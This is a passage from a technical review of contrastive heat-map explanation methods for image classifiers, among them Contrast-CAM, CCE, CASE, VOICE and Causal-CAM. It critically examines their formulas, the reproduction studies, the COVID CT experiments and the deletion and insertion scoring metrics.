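Wang and Wang also tried two simpler contrasts. Subtracting the plain average over all the other classes hardly changed the Grad-CAM map, since hundreds of unrelated classes mostly cancel out. Subtracting only the strongest competing class gives the margin over the runner-up, and the resulting maps for the top two classes are exact negatives of each other. They object that this leaves out the third class. In one photograph, a bird's head supported both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third, shiny cowbird, but only the weighted contrast showed that it supported the cowbird more.

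### Testing the probability map, and repeating the tests

Wang and Wang tested nine convolutional networks on 50,000 ImageNet images, nudging every pixel in the direction given by each kind of explanation. Nudges based on the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy most. Nudges based on the plain logit gradient mainly raised the logit and did not improve accuracy.

In another test, the researchers blurred part of each image and kept the rest. The map for a class has positive regions, which favour the class, and negative regions, which count against it. Keeping only the positive regions should raise the probability of that class relative to its main competitor, and keeping only the negative ones should lower it. They used five collections of closely related classes, such as birds, aircraft and dishes, and tested only images whose second most probable class had a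 probability above 0.1.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the work with their own code. They used only the bird collection for the blurring test, and they blurred the same number of pixels for each method so that no method could gain by marking larger areas. The table gives relative probabilities from both studies for Grad-CAM maps of birds. Before blurring, the top class had about 0.71 and the runner-up 0.29.

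| Regions kept | Wang and Wang: logit | Wang and Wang: probability | Eriksson and colleagues: logit | Eriksson and colleagues: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the top class | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Against the top class | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| For the runner-up | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Against the runner-up | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The benefit is clearest in the runner-up rows. Keeping the regions that the probability map marks in the runner-up's favour puts it clearly ahead of the top class, while keeping those the logit map marks leaves it behind. The logit maps for the two birds are nearly the same, so they don't show which regions favour one bird over the other.

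Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed the pattern of the nudging experiment, but the published formula contained errors, and they learned from the original researchers that the limit on each nudge had been 0.003, not the printed 0.001. They could not reproduce the look of the heat maps. Theirs had much larger negative areas, contrary to a claim in the original appendix. They suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper does not describe the plotting method. The picture a user sees may therefore depend a good deal on plotting choices.

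Their sharper criticism of the numbers is that a map built from the gradient of the probability will naturally do better than a logit map when the score is itself a probability, and they call the results "very expected". This is mostly right, although the outcome was not quite guaranteed, since blurring half an image is a large change. The experiment shows that the method does what its formula is designed to do, but not that it explains the network well.

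The results also depend on restricting the test to images with a close runner-up. When Eriksson and colleagues kept only images whose runner-up had a probability below 0.1, the top class's probability averaged 0.985. Keeping only its positive regions gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the probability map, so the advantage disappeared. The results for the negative regions still differed, at 0.442 and 0.351. The two maps also looked the same to them when the runner-up's probability was near zero. They point out that the softmax gradient vanishes as one class's probability approaches 1, the same shrinkage that affects Contrast-CAM when Q equals P. The margin over a named Q doesn't shrink this way, so it suits confident networks better, whether their predictions are right or wrong.

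The reproduction also tried a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. Its Grad-CAM maps were mostly nonsense with or without the contrast, probably because positions inside the network no longer correspond to places in the image. A method that traces the influence between patches back to the input worked better. For a picture of noodles and rice, it highlighted the noodles for "pad thai" and the rice for the rice dish. Starting from the probability sharpened the result.

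### Changing the image before comparing gradients

All the methods so far use gradients at the original image. In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) first look for a changed image $x_c$ on which the network favours Q, then compare it with the original. Their method, CCE, has three stages.

1. Starting from the original $x_0$, search for an image that minimises $Z_P(x_c)^2 - Z_Q(x_c)^2 + \gamma D$, where $Z_P$ and $Z_Q$ are the logits of P and Q, $D$ measures how far the other logits have moved, and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. The changed image must stay within a distance of 2.0 from $x_0$.
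2. Compute a Grad-CAM map for Q, without ReLU, on both images. Average the original's over copies with slight noise, and repeat the search to get several changed images.
3. Subtract. Regions where Q's map has grown form the negative map, and regions where it has shrunk form the positive map.

For a photograph of a flamingo and the question "Why flamingo rather than spoonbill?", the negative map marks the head and the positive map marks the body. Wang and colleagues interpret the positive map as showing what the two birds have in common. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with a contrastive question, whose answer should leave out shared features.

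The objective is also odd as printed. Because it squares the logits, the search pushes P's logit towards zero, and if Q's logit starts below zero, the search can lower the objective by making that logit more negative.

CCE changes the image very little. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, here between 0 and 1. A total distance of 2.0 spread evenly over them comes to about 0.005 each, or little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Nobody looking at $x_c$ would see a spoonbill's bill where the flamingo's had been. Unlike Contrast-CAM, CCE does intervene on the image, but its intervention is more like the invisible perturbations used to fool classifiers than the edit that a person asking about spoonbills has in mind.

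Wang and colleagues report slightly better deletion and insertion results for CCE than for Contrast-CAM. On the overall score, insertion minus deletion, CCE gets 40.06 against 39.26 on ResNet-50 and 40.99 against 35.82 on VGG-19. However, they scored a blend of the positive and negative maps for "Why P?", so these scores are weak evidence about contrast. CCE took 4.17 seconds per image and Contrast-CAM took 0.93.

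They also asked 100 engineering students to rate, from 1 to 5, how much different maps convinced them of the network's result. CCE averaged 4.34 and Grad-CAM 4.02. These ratings are evidence that the maps are plausible, but they don't show whether the maps are faithful.

### Removing what confusable classes share

CASE, the method that Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, propose, doesn't ask the user for a Q. It looks up which classes the network most often confuses with the target on a set of validation images, and takes the top three. If $\gamma_u$ is the gradient of the target's logit at the chosen layer and $\bar\gamma$ is the average gradient of the three confusable classes, CASE uses

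$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

The fraction measures how much of the target's gradient lies along the average, and the constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Subtracting this component leaves a gradient perpendicular to $\bar\gamma$. CASE multiplies this gradient by the channels, applies ReLU and enlarges the result.

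CASE removes the target's entire component along the rival's direction, even when that component points the opposite way, so its results differ from those of subtracting the rival's weights. In the worked example, with flamingo as the only confusable class, the channel weights for body and neck are (1, 0.6) for the target and (1, −0.4) for the rival. CASE leaves (0.34, 0.86), so the body keeps some weight although it has the same weight for both birds. With fox as the rival, at (−0.5, 0), CASE leaves (0, 0.6). The body loses all its weight, although it is what most distinguishes a spoonbill from a fox in this network.

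The gradients of real confusable classes probably point in roughly the same direction as the target's, so the fox case would be rare. CASE also fails Wang and Wang's test for linear classifiers. Adding 1 to the body weight of every class changes no probability, but it changes CASE's weights against flamingo from (0.34, 0.86) to (0.19, 0.96).

Another worry is that nothing may remain if the target's gradient lies almost entirely along $\bar\gamma$. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps, and in every one the remainder was at least a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. That rules out blank maps, but a remainder of one per cent would also pass, and stretching the colours would make it look like strong evidence.

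Williamson and colleagues tested whether CASE finds pixels that matter by removing the hottest 5% and measuring how far the confidence in P fell. On ResNet-50 the average fall was 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on this network and the other three. On VGG-19, two variants of Grad-CAM did better than CASE: LayerCAM had a fall of 0.154 and Score-CAM 0.147, against 0.132 for CASE. The paper's text says Grad-CAM++ also did better, but its table gives that method a fall of 0.102. Williamson and colleagues explain CASE's lower scores by noting that the pixels that set a class apart need not be the ones that most support it.

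### Does the map change when Q changes?

Before scoring a contrastive map, researchers should quickly check that it depends on Q by comparing maps for different choices of Q, with the image, the network and P held fixed. If the map is the same for a class that looks like P and for an unrelated class, Q has had no effect and the map addresses only the question "Why P?". The comparison should include at least one Q close to P and one distant from it, because maps for two distant classes, such as golf ball and minibus, can be similar without indicating a problem. In the spoonbill example, the hottest cell moves from the neck to the body when Q changes from flamingo to fox.

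Prabhushankar and colleagues also applied Contrast-CAM to a network that scores image quality, and asked why a photograph of a lighthouse got 0.58 rather than 0.75 or 1. The loss is $(P - Q)^2$, where P is the network's score and Q is the contrast score, and its gradient is $2(P - Q)$ times the gradient of P. Because the network has only one output, changing Q can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the map. The paper reports that distortion in the lighthouse explains the gap to 0.75, and that the cliff and part of the sky also contribute to the gap to 1. But the network scored the image in patches and the researchers did not scale the maps, so the larger multiplier for Q = 1 may simply have made more patches visible.

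Williamson and colleagues turned a related check into a statistical test that changes the class the map is meant to explain.

1. Sample 1,000 validation images and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each image, compute one map for the top class and one for the runner-up.
3. Take the hottest 5% of pixels in each map and record what share of them the two maps have in common.
4. Test whether the median share is below 50%, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

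A small p-value means the method gives different maps for the two classes by this standard. A value near 1 means the overlap is typically well above half. The ImageNet results, with five methods from the Grad-CAM family for comparison, were as follows.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
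| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

Grad-CAM fails on three of the four networks, which supports the complaint that its maps for competing classes look alike. On DenseNet, every method passes when the test uses the final convolutional layer, where on average fewer than 20 channels are active for a class. When the researchers switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where nearly all channels are active, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. Because the result can depend on the layer, reports of such a test should name the one used.

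The threshold is lenient. Two random sets of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%, so a method can pass with nine times the overlap expected by chance. Random heat maps would also pass easily, so passing does not show that a map is right. Score-CAM passes on ResNet, although Williamson and colleagues describe its maps in their examples as often identical for the two classes or missing.

Contrastive methods also have an advantage in this test by design. The margin map for P over Q is the exact negative of the map for Q over P, so after ReLU the two have no positive cell in common. CASE separates its maps less completely, but it also removes what the target shares with its usual competing classes, which often include the runner-up. The result is therefore good evidence against Grad-CAM on these networks but weak evidence for CASE. Keeping P fixed and changing Q is a more demanding test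 of a contrastive method.

### Variation across contrasts as a measure of uncertainty

In *VOICE*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) treat the variation across Q as a measure of the explanation's uncertainty. They compute a contrast map for every class with a probability above 0.00001, then take the variance of the maps at each pixel. For the photograph of the dog and the cat, the VGG-16 network's uncertainty lies around the region that Grad-CAM highlights, especially on the dog's snout.

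In the weight formula, the average $\sum_i p_i\,\alpha_k^i$ is the same for every Q, so it cancels out of this variance, at least if the maps go through no ReLU and no separate rescaling. This leaves the variance of ordinary Grad-CAM maps across the plausible classes. The uncertain regions are therefore those that support some of these classes much more than others, and P affects the result only as one of the plausible classes.

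Prabhushankar and AlRegib expected the uncertainty map to overlap the original heat map more when the network was wrong. They measured overlap as the area the two maps share divided by the total area they cover. On 500 ImageNet images, the average overlap for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 was 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. Overlap was higher for wrong predictions across all four explanation methods and all five convolutional networks they tried.

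The sixth network, a Swin Transformer, fit the pattern less well. With Grad-CAM++, the overlap was higher for correct predictions (0.21) than for wrong ones (0.18). Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to the network's coarse 7 by 7 grid, which creates false overlap when enlarged. Counting only the hottest parts of each map reversed the order but left little overlap to compare. At the strictest setting, it was 0.02 for correct predictions and 0.04 for wrong ones. These figures are averages over many images, so they do not show how reliably a high overlap would identify a single mistake.

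## Separating causal features from context

In 2021 Prabhushankar and AlRegib combined several contrastive maps to estimate which parts of a Grad-CAM map show context, subtracted those parts, and called the remainder causal. The method answers "Why P?" and uses Q only to help find the context. A year later AlRegib and Prabhushankar called it Causal-CAM and listed it among the correlation methods that make no interventions. Chen et al. (2022) designed the similarly named C-CAM, a different method, for outlining organs in medical images.

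Prabhushankar and AlRegib tried the method on networks that classify chest CT scans as COVID-positive or COVID-negative. A doctor using such a network would want to know whether its prediction depends on damaged lung tissue or on something that merely tends to appear in the same scans.

### What counts as a causal feature

The 2021 paper defines causal features, $C$, as those whose presence in a scan makes the decision P more likely and whose absence makes it less likely. Context features, $B$, are those that help distinguish P from Q, whether or not they cause P.

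The first definition comes from probabilistic theories of causation, in which a cause raises the probability of its effect. Raising the probability is not enough to show causation, because two effects of a common cause also raise each other's probability. Suppose that scans of infected patients often have a printed letter in the corner, but the network responds only to the lesions. The network labels scans with the letter "positive" more often, so the letter meets the definition even though erasing it would not change the network's answer.

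Prabhushankar and AlRegib credit the division into causal and context features to *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016), but that paper drew two separate distinctions. The first is between object features, which respond mostly inside the box around an object, and context features, which respond mostly outside it. The second is between causal features, which cause the object to be in the scene, and anticausal features, which the object causes. For a car, a road is a causal feature and wheels are an anticausal one. In all 20 categories tested, anticausal features tended to be object features, but the paper found no consistent link between context features and causal ones. In its terms, a COVID lesion is anticausal because the infection produces it.

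The 2021 paper sets aside the location-based definitions, so this misreading does not affect its formula. But the misreading removes the support for the idea that passively observing images yields a set of causal features and a set of context features that together lead to the network's decision.

### The set argument

The argument starts from the assumption that a Grad-CAM map for P highlights both kinds of feature:

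$$\mathcal{G}_P = C_P \cup B_P$$

Removing the context then leaves the features that are causal and not context:

$$C_P \setminus B_P = \mathcal{G}_P - B_P$$

This step is valid for sets. If the map covers a lesion and a rib, and only the rib is context, removing the context leaves the lesion. But the subtraction also removes any feature that belongs to both sets. In a two-class network, the probability of P depends only on the margin, so any feature that makes P more likely makes Q less likely by the same amount. Such a feature helps to tell P from Q, so it is a context feature by the paper's definition. Every causal feature is therefore also context, and $C_P \setminus B_P$ is empty. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) similarly notes that the maps from HiResCAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM, are already contrastive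 if a two-class network has a single logit.

Because the context features are unknown, Prabhushankar and AlRegib estimate them from three contrastive maps. They produce each map by backpropagating a loss with a different pair of target values for P and Q.

| Map | Question | Target for P | Target for Q | Intended content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{C}_{P,Q}$ | "Why P or Q?" | 1 | 1 | Approximately all features |
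| $\mathcal{C}_{\bar P,\bar Q}$ | "Why neither P nor Q?" | 0 | 0 | Features that favour neither class |
| $\mathcal{C}_{P,\bar P}$ | "Why not P with 100% confidence?" | 1 | 0 | Unresolved causal features |

The estimate of context is the first map minus the other two:

$$B_P = \mathcal{C}_{P,Q} - \mathcal{C}_{\bar P,\bar Q} - \mathcal{C}_{P,\bar P}$$

This does not give the intended answer if it is read as a set operation. If the first map contains everything, $B_P$ is everything except the features in the other two maps. Subtracting $B_P$ from the Grad-CAM map then leaves only the features that Grad-CAM shares with those two, which would explain why the network chose neither class or why it was not fully confident in P. A lesion that the network used with full confidence would be removed as context.

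The choice of targets is also surprising because, of the four possible pairs of zeros and ones for P and Q, the method leaves out 0 for P and 1 for Q. That pair corresponds to "Why P, rather than Q?", the only question that matches the definition of context as whatever distinguishes P from Q.

### One sum of channel weights

In practice the method never forms any sets. It adds and subtracts channel weights, then builds a single map from the result:

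$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k -\big[\alpha_k - \alpha_k^{P,Q} + \alpha_k^{\bar P,\bar Q} + \alpha_k^{P,\bar P}\big]A^k\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the Grad-CAM weight of channel $k$ for P, and the other three are normalised weights from the contrastive maps.

A signed sum differs from a set difference in two ways. A set difference removes any region that is in both sets, but subtraction leaves a region with a value of 3 if its Grad-CAM value is 5 and its context value is 2. A set difference also never includes a region outside the Grad-CAM map, but if such a region's values before ReLU are −1 and −3, subtraction gives it a value of 2 and it appears in the result. Something like the second case seems to have occurred in the experiment. The 2021 paper shows a scan whose causal features and Grad-CAM features lie in different regions, although under the set argument the causal region must lie inside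 the Grad-CAM region.

The three contrastive maps also contain less new information than their names suggest. As in Contrast-CAM, each contrastive weight is a mixture of the channel's ordinary Grad-CAM weights for P and Q. If normalising only rescales the weights, the bracket reduces to $a\,\alpha_k^P + b\,\alpha_k^Q$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every channel. Before ReLU, the "causal" map of a scan is then a weighted sum of its Grad-CAM maps for the two classes.

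The blend depends on the loss and the normalisation, and the 2021 paper specifies neither. The cross-entropy loss from the previous section would give a blank map, because it is zero for the target (0, 0) whatever the network's output. Binary cross-entropy could replace it. It converts each logit separately into a number between 0 and 1, and its slope with respect to that logit is this number minus the target. Suppose the numbers are 0.9 for P and 0.2 for Q.

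| Term in the bracket | Multiple of $\alpha_k^P$ | Multiple of $\alpha_k^Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_k$ | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| $-\alpha_k^{P,Q}$ | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| $+\alpha_k^{\bar P,\bar Q}$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| $+\alpha_k^{P,\bar P}$ | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The minus sign outside the bracket turns these into −1.9 and −1.2, so the map would highlight channels that count against both classes, especially P. Prabhushankar and AlRegib explain the minus sign by saying that gradients point away from the minimum. That makes sense for the gradient of a loss, which falls as the evidence for its target grows, but $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of a logit. Reversing its sign produces the counterfactual map of Selvaraju and colleagues, which shows evidence against P. Normalising the contrastive weights changes the numbers in the table and could change the signs of the totals, so reimplementing the method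 from the formula could produce quite different maps.

The method needs one backward pass for Grad-CAM and three for the contrastive maps. Prabhushankar and AlRegib say that $N$ classes generally require $2^N$ passes, one for each combination of classes, and recommend the method only when there are few classes. Ten classes would need 1,024 passes, and the 14 traffic signs mentioned earlier would need 16,384. But if the maps are computed as described, $N$ backward passes are enough, because every contrastive weight is a mixture of the $N$ Grad-CAM weights. The number of combinations to add up would still grow as $2^N$, and it is unclear what most of them would mean.

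### Accuracy on masked scans

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2021) trained five networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169) on a public collection that they describe as 349 positive and 463 negative scans. Yang, He and colleagues (2020), who built the collection, give the number of negative scans as both 463 and 397 in *COVID-CT-Dataset*. *Targeted Self Supervision for Classification on a Small COVID-19 CT Scan Dataset* (2020) describes a version with 397 negatives, divided into 543 scans for training and 203 for testing. Prabhushankar and AlRegib probably used this test set, because the accuracies in their transfer tables are multiples of 1/203.

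The usual deletion and insertion tests record the probability of P as pixels disappear or return. Prabhushankar and AlRegib found that with two classes this probability rarely falls far, even with most of the pixels gone, so they recorded accuracy instead:

1. Compute a map for each test scan and choose a threshold.
2. Keep the pixels whose heat exceeds the threshold and set all the others to zero.
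3. Run the network on the masked scan and check whether its answer is correct.
4. Average over the test set, then repeat with the next threshold.

They call this "deletion", although it keeps the hottest pixels, which the usual deletion test removes first. The test therefore measures whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient, and high accuracy is a good result. Their "insertion" keeps the coolest pixels. They report 81 thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.01, but that range contains only 71.

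At any given threshold, the causal maps cover less of the scan than Grad-CAM's, so comparing accuracies threshold by threshold would favour Grad-CAM. Prabhushankar and AlRegib instead plotted accuracy against the Huffman-coded size of the masked scan divided by that of the original. Huffman coding is a compression method that gives the shortest codes to the most common values, so a scan that is mostly black takes up little space. At an accuracy of roughly 65%, the causal masks had a smaller coded size than the Grad-CAM masks. They report that the insertion plot also supports the method, but they don't explain which direction on the plot would indicate support.

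Coded size is an imperfect measure of area. Keeping 1,000 pixels of lung tissue in many shades of grey increases it considerably, while keeping 1,000 pixels of black border adds nothing because the masked scan is already black there. A map can therefore look compact because it highlights dark or uniform parts of the scan. A count of the pixels kept would have measured the masks' size directly.

Accuracy also has a drawback, because it compares the network's answer with the patient's true label, while causal features are supposed to explain the network's decision P. If the network misclassifies a complete scan, a mask scores higher when it happens to reverse the mistake than when it preserves it. The share of scans on which the network gives the same answer with and without the mask would fit the definition better.

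### Testing the masks on other networks

In a second experiment, Prabhushankar and AlRegib made the masks with one network and gave the masked scans to the other four. With five thresholds for each of the four networks, this gave 20 comparisons with Grad-CAM.

| Network that made the masks | Reported wins for the causal masks | Count from the table's cells |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19 of 20 | 19 wins |
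| ResNet-34 | 10 of 20 | Apparently 7 wins, 2 ties, 11 losses |

With ResNet-18, the causal masks also had the smaller coded size at all five thresholds. This is the best evidence for the method, because the masks kept less of each scan, yet the other networks classified the scans correctly more often. With ResNet-34, however, the causal masks did no better than Grad-CAM's by the paper's count and slightly worse by the recount.

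The size of the test set limits both results. One scan is worth 0.49 percentage points, so a gap of one point is about two scans. For an accuracy of 65% on 203 scans the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{203}} \approx 0.033$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 72%. A network that answered "negative" every time would score about 53% if the test set has the same mix as the 746 scans, so even the distance between 65% and a constant answer is only moderate.

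Comparing two masks on the same scans is more precise than this, because only the scans where their results differ count. If there were 30 such scans, one mask would have to do better on at least 21 of them for the difference to be significant in a two-sided sign test at the 5% level. That is a lead of 12 scans, or 5.9 points, so a lead of a point or two could easily be chance.

Nineteen wins out of 20 would still be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but all 20 use the same scans, and the mask at a high threshold lies inside the mask at a lower one. The scans are not fully independent either, because the 349 positive scans come from 216 patients, and Yang and colleagues note that scans of the same patient look very similar. Repeating the experiment with other random splits by patient would show how much the count of wins varies.

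### Does the evidence support the word "causal"?

Prabhushankar and AlRegib rely on observation because interventions can be unethical or impossible, citing COVID scans as an example. As with the seismic sections, researchers can still experiment on the network when they can't experiment on the patient. The two authors black out parts of stored scans thousands of times to score their maps, but they find the features without varying any input.

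Blacking out part of an image is an intervention on the network's input. Lopez-Paz and colleagues, who also did this, state that it is not an intervention on the scene.

The masked scans therefore provide some causal evidence that the highlighted pixels are often enough for a correct answer. It is harder to tell whether other pixels would work as well, because the experiment has no control with random masks. A suitable control would keep a random patch of the same size and shape in each scan, for instance by moving the causal mask to another position. If accuracy stayed near 65%, the location of the highlighted pixels would matter little. An entirely black scan would be another useful control. If a network calls it "positive", it may also call a positive scan with almost everything masked "positive", regardless of what the few visible pixels show.

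Transfer between networks makes it less likely that the masks merely reflect a quirk of ResNet-18. It doesn't fill this gap, though, because all five networks learned from the same scans and could have learned the same misleading clues from them.

The collection could contain many such clues. Yang and colleagues cut the positive scans out of figures in medRxiv and bioRxiv preprints, and took the negatives from four other sources, including a lung cancer dataset and a teaching database. A network could learn to recognise differences in cropping, resolution or printed marks. Yang and colleagues argue that the images remain useful, and a radiologist they consulted said that experienced doctors can diagnose from poor copies. This addresses image quality, but not whether a network can tell the sources apart.

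### Causal regions that people could not interpret

Prabhushankar and AlRegib also examined individual maps. In one positive scan, a red circle marks the region showing COVID. Grad-CAM missed it, and the causal map highlighted the bottom right of the scan instead. ResNet-18 classified both masked versions correctly, with more confidence when given the "causal" pixels. In a second positive scan, the two maps highlighted different regions and led to equal confidence. Prabhushankar and AlRegib infer that context features make a map interpretable to people while causal features help the network classify, and they call for networks whose causal features people can understand.

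Their inference assumes that the map is faithful. If it is, the network has probably learned a clue outside the lesion, like the cross on the tumour X-rays described earlier. But the map could also highlight the bottom right because of the signs and normalisation in the formula, and higher confidence on one masked scan does not rule that out. In 2022 AlRegib and Prabhushankar returned to the first scan and concluded, more critically, that the network "has learned to classify correctly but with the wrong features", and that the deletion and insertion scores, which favoured Causal-CAM, did not reflect this.

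A more direct test would separate lesion from context by position. In a study of kidney stones removed from patients, Villegas-Jimenez et al. (2023), in *Causal Scoring Medical Image Explanations*, split each image into the stone and its surroundings and measured how strongly the network's features depended on each. They outlined the stones by hand in one version of the experiment and with Grad-CAM in another. The hand-drawn outlines suit this test better because they do not depend on the kind of map being tested.

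The same could be done for the COVID networks, since Yang and colleagues supply lung outlines for their training scans. Blacking out only the lungs would show whether a network can still distinguish positive scans from negative ones. If it can, it has learned something other than the disease, and a heat map that highlights the corner of the scan may be accurate.

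## Scoring a heat map by deletion and insertion

The accuracy test on masked CT scans is a variant of an older way to score heat maps. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two "causal metrics", deletion and insertion, because researchers had mostly relied on people to judge heat maps, either by asking users whether they trusted a map or by checking whether its heat fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Like Jacovi and Goldberg later, Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to keep human judgement out of the test. If a network labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road, a map that correctly highlights the road loses marks because the road is outside the box. An automatic test would also be cheaper than one that relies on people.

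Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) report both deletion and insertion scores in *POLY-CAM*, but say that the scores should never replace looking at the maps, partly because the edited images no longer resemble natural ones. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but looking at a map tests only whether it is plausible.

### The procedure

Deletion works as follows.

1. Run the network on the original image and record the probability of P.
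2. Rank the pixels from hottest to coolest.
3. Set the next batch of pixels in the ranking to a constant value, run the network again and record the new probability of P.
4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A good map should make the probability fall early, which gives a small area. Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, hottest first, so a good map makes the probability rise early and gives a large area. (The published pseudocode for insertion takes its first probability from the original image instead of the blurred one, presumably by mistake.)

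For example, a photograph might have four regions: a spoonbill's beak, its body, some reeds and some water. Map A ranks them in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse.

| Regions removed | Map A removes | Probability | Map B removes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.9 | – | 0.9 |
| 1 | beak | 0.4 | water | 0.8 |
| 2 | body | 0.2 | reeds | 0.5 |
| 3 | reeds | 0.1 | body | 0.2 |
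| 4 | water | 0.1 | beak | 0.1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the area. Each step covers a quarter of the image, and the first and last probabilities count half:

$$\text{A: } \tfrac14(0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.30 \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac14(0.45 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 0.50$$

Map A wins on deletion because the network depends heavily on the beak.

The same table also gives the insertion scores if both tests use the same replacement value. Map A ranks the beak first, so its first insertion produces a picture with only the beak visible. Map B's deletion test produces the same picture after three removals, where the classifier's probability is 0.2. Map A's insertion curve is therefore map B's deletion curve in reverse (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9), with an area of 0.50, and map B's insertion area is 0.30. In general, a map's insertion area equals the deletion area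 of the reversed ranking.

Deletion removes the hottest pixels from an otherwise intact image, so an early fall in the class score suggests that they are necessary. Insertion shows the hottest pixels without the rest, so an early rise suggests that they are sufficient. Neither area under the curve identifies a necessary or sufficient set, because each averages the score over every stage, including late deletion stages where almost nothing of the image is left. Two curves can have equal areas even if the label changes at different points.

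### Maps made from random masks

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues tested with these metrics, makes heat maps without gradients. It needs only the network's input and output.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop it at a random offset. The result is a mask $M_i$ with values between 0 and 1.
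3. Multiply the image $I$ by the mask, which darkens some areas, and record the probability of P, $f(I \odot M_i)$.
4. After $N$ masks, compute the heat of each pixel $\lambda$ as

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

This estimates the average probability of P when pixel $\lambda$ is visible. A pixel that makes no difference gets the average over all masks rather than zero, so only differences in heat within a map are meaningful. The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable. It also avoids scattered single-pixel changes, which can cause large, unwarranted changes in a network's output.

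Unlike Grad-CAM, RISE intervenes on the image, and its random masks make it something like a randomised experiment. But it is slow. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In *Believe The HiPe*, Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) measured about 24 to 26 seconds per image for RISE, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

The original comparison used ImageNet and included Grad-CAM, the sliding window and LIME. The sliding window covers one square of the image at a time, and LIME fits a linear model to the network's output as segments of the image are removed.

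| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE does best in every column. It also has an advantage, because it learns what matters by hiding parts of the image, which is also how the metrics score it. Cooper and colleagues argue that their own method, HiPe, which hides ever smaller regions, should do well for the same reason. HiPe had the best insertion scores on two datasets (tied with Grad-CAM on one), but most of the other methods beat it on deletion, so the advantage does not guarantee a good result.

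In the table, insertion scores are better for ResNet-50, but every deletion score is better for VGG-16. Petsiuk and colleagues' claim that the scores are better for ResNet-50 because it is the better classifier therefore holds only for insertion. If a network's confidence drops easily, all maps get low deletion areas, so the scores can only be used to rank maps for the same network.

### Choices that change the score

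Researchers choose several settings for this automatic test, and their choices are not always the same. Batch size, the number of pixels changed per step, affects how closely the recorded points follow the curve. If the example removed two regions at a time, map A's area would be 0.35 instead of 0.30, map B's would stay at 0.50, and the gap would shrink by a quarter. Cooper and colleagues change 1% of the pixels per step, and Englebert and colleagues use 224 steps of 224 pixels. Smaller batches require more runs of the network. With 224 steps, testing one method on 2,000 images with two metrics takes almost 900,000 runs. Ties between pixels can also affect the score, because ReLU sets many pixels of a Grad-CAM map to exactly zero and their order then depends on the sorting routine.

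The score is usually computed from the softmax probability of P, which does not change in proportion to the logit margin between P and its rivals. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 10 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993, while a fall from 2 to −2 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.12. The area under the curve therefore depends mostly on when a rival overtakes P. The probability can also rise during deletion if the removed pixels supported a rival. Using the logit of P avoids both effects, but ignores the other classes. Logits also have no fixed scale, so images with large logits can dominate an average.

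On ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues scored the maps for the predicted class. Using the true class instead makes no difference when the network is right. When it is wrong, the true class may start at a probability of 0.05, and the deletion area will probably be tiny whichever pixels are deleted first. Including such images improves every map's deletion score.

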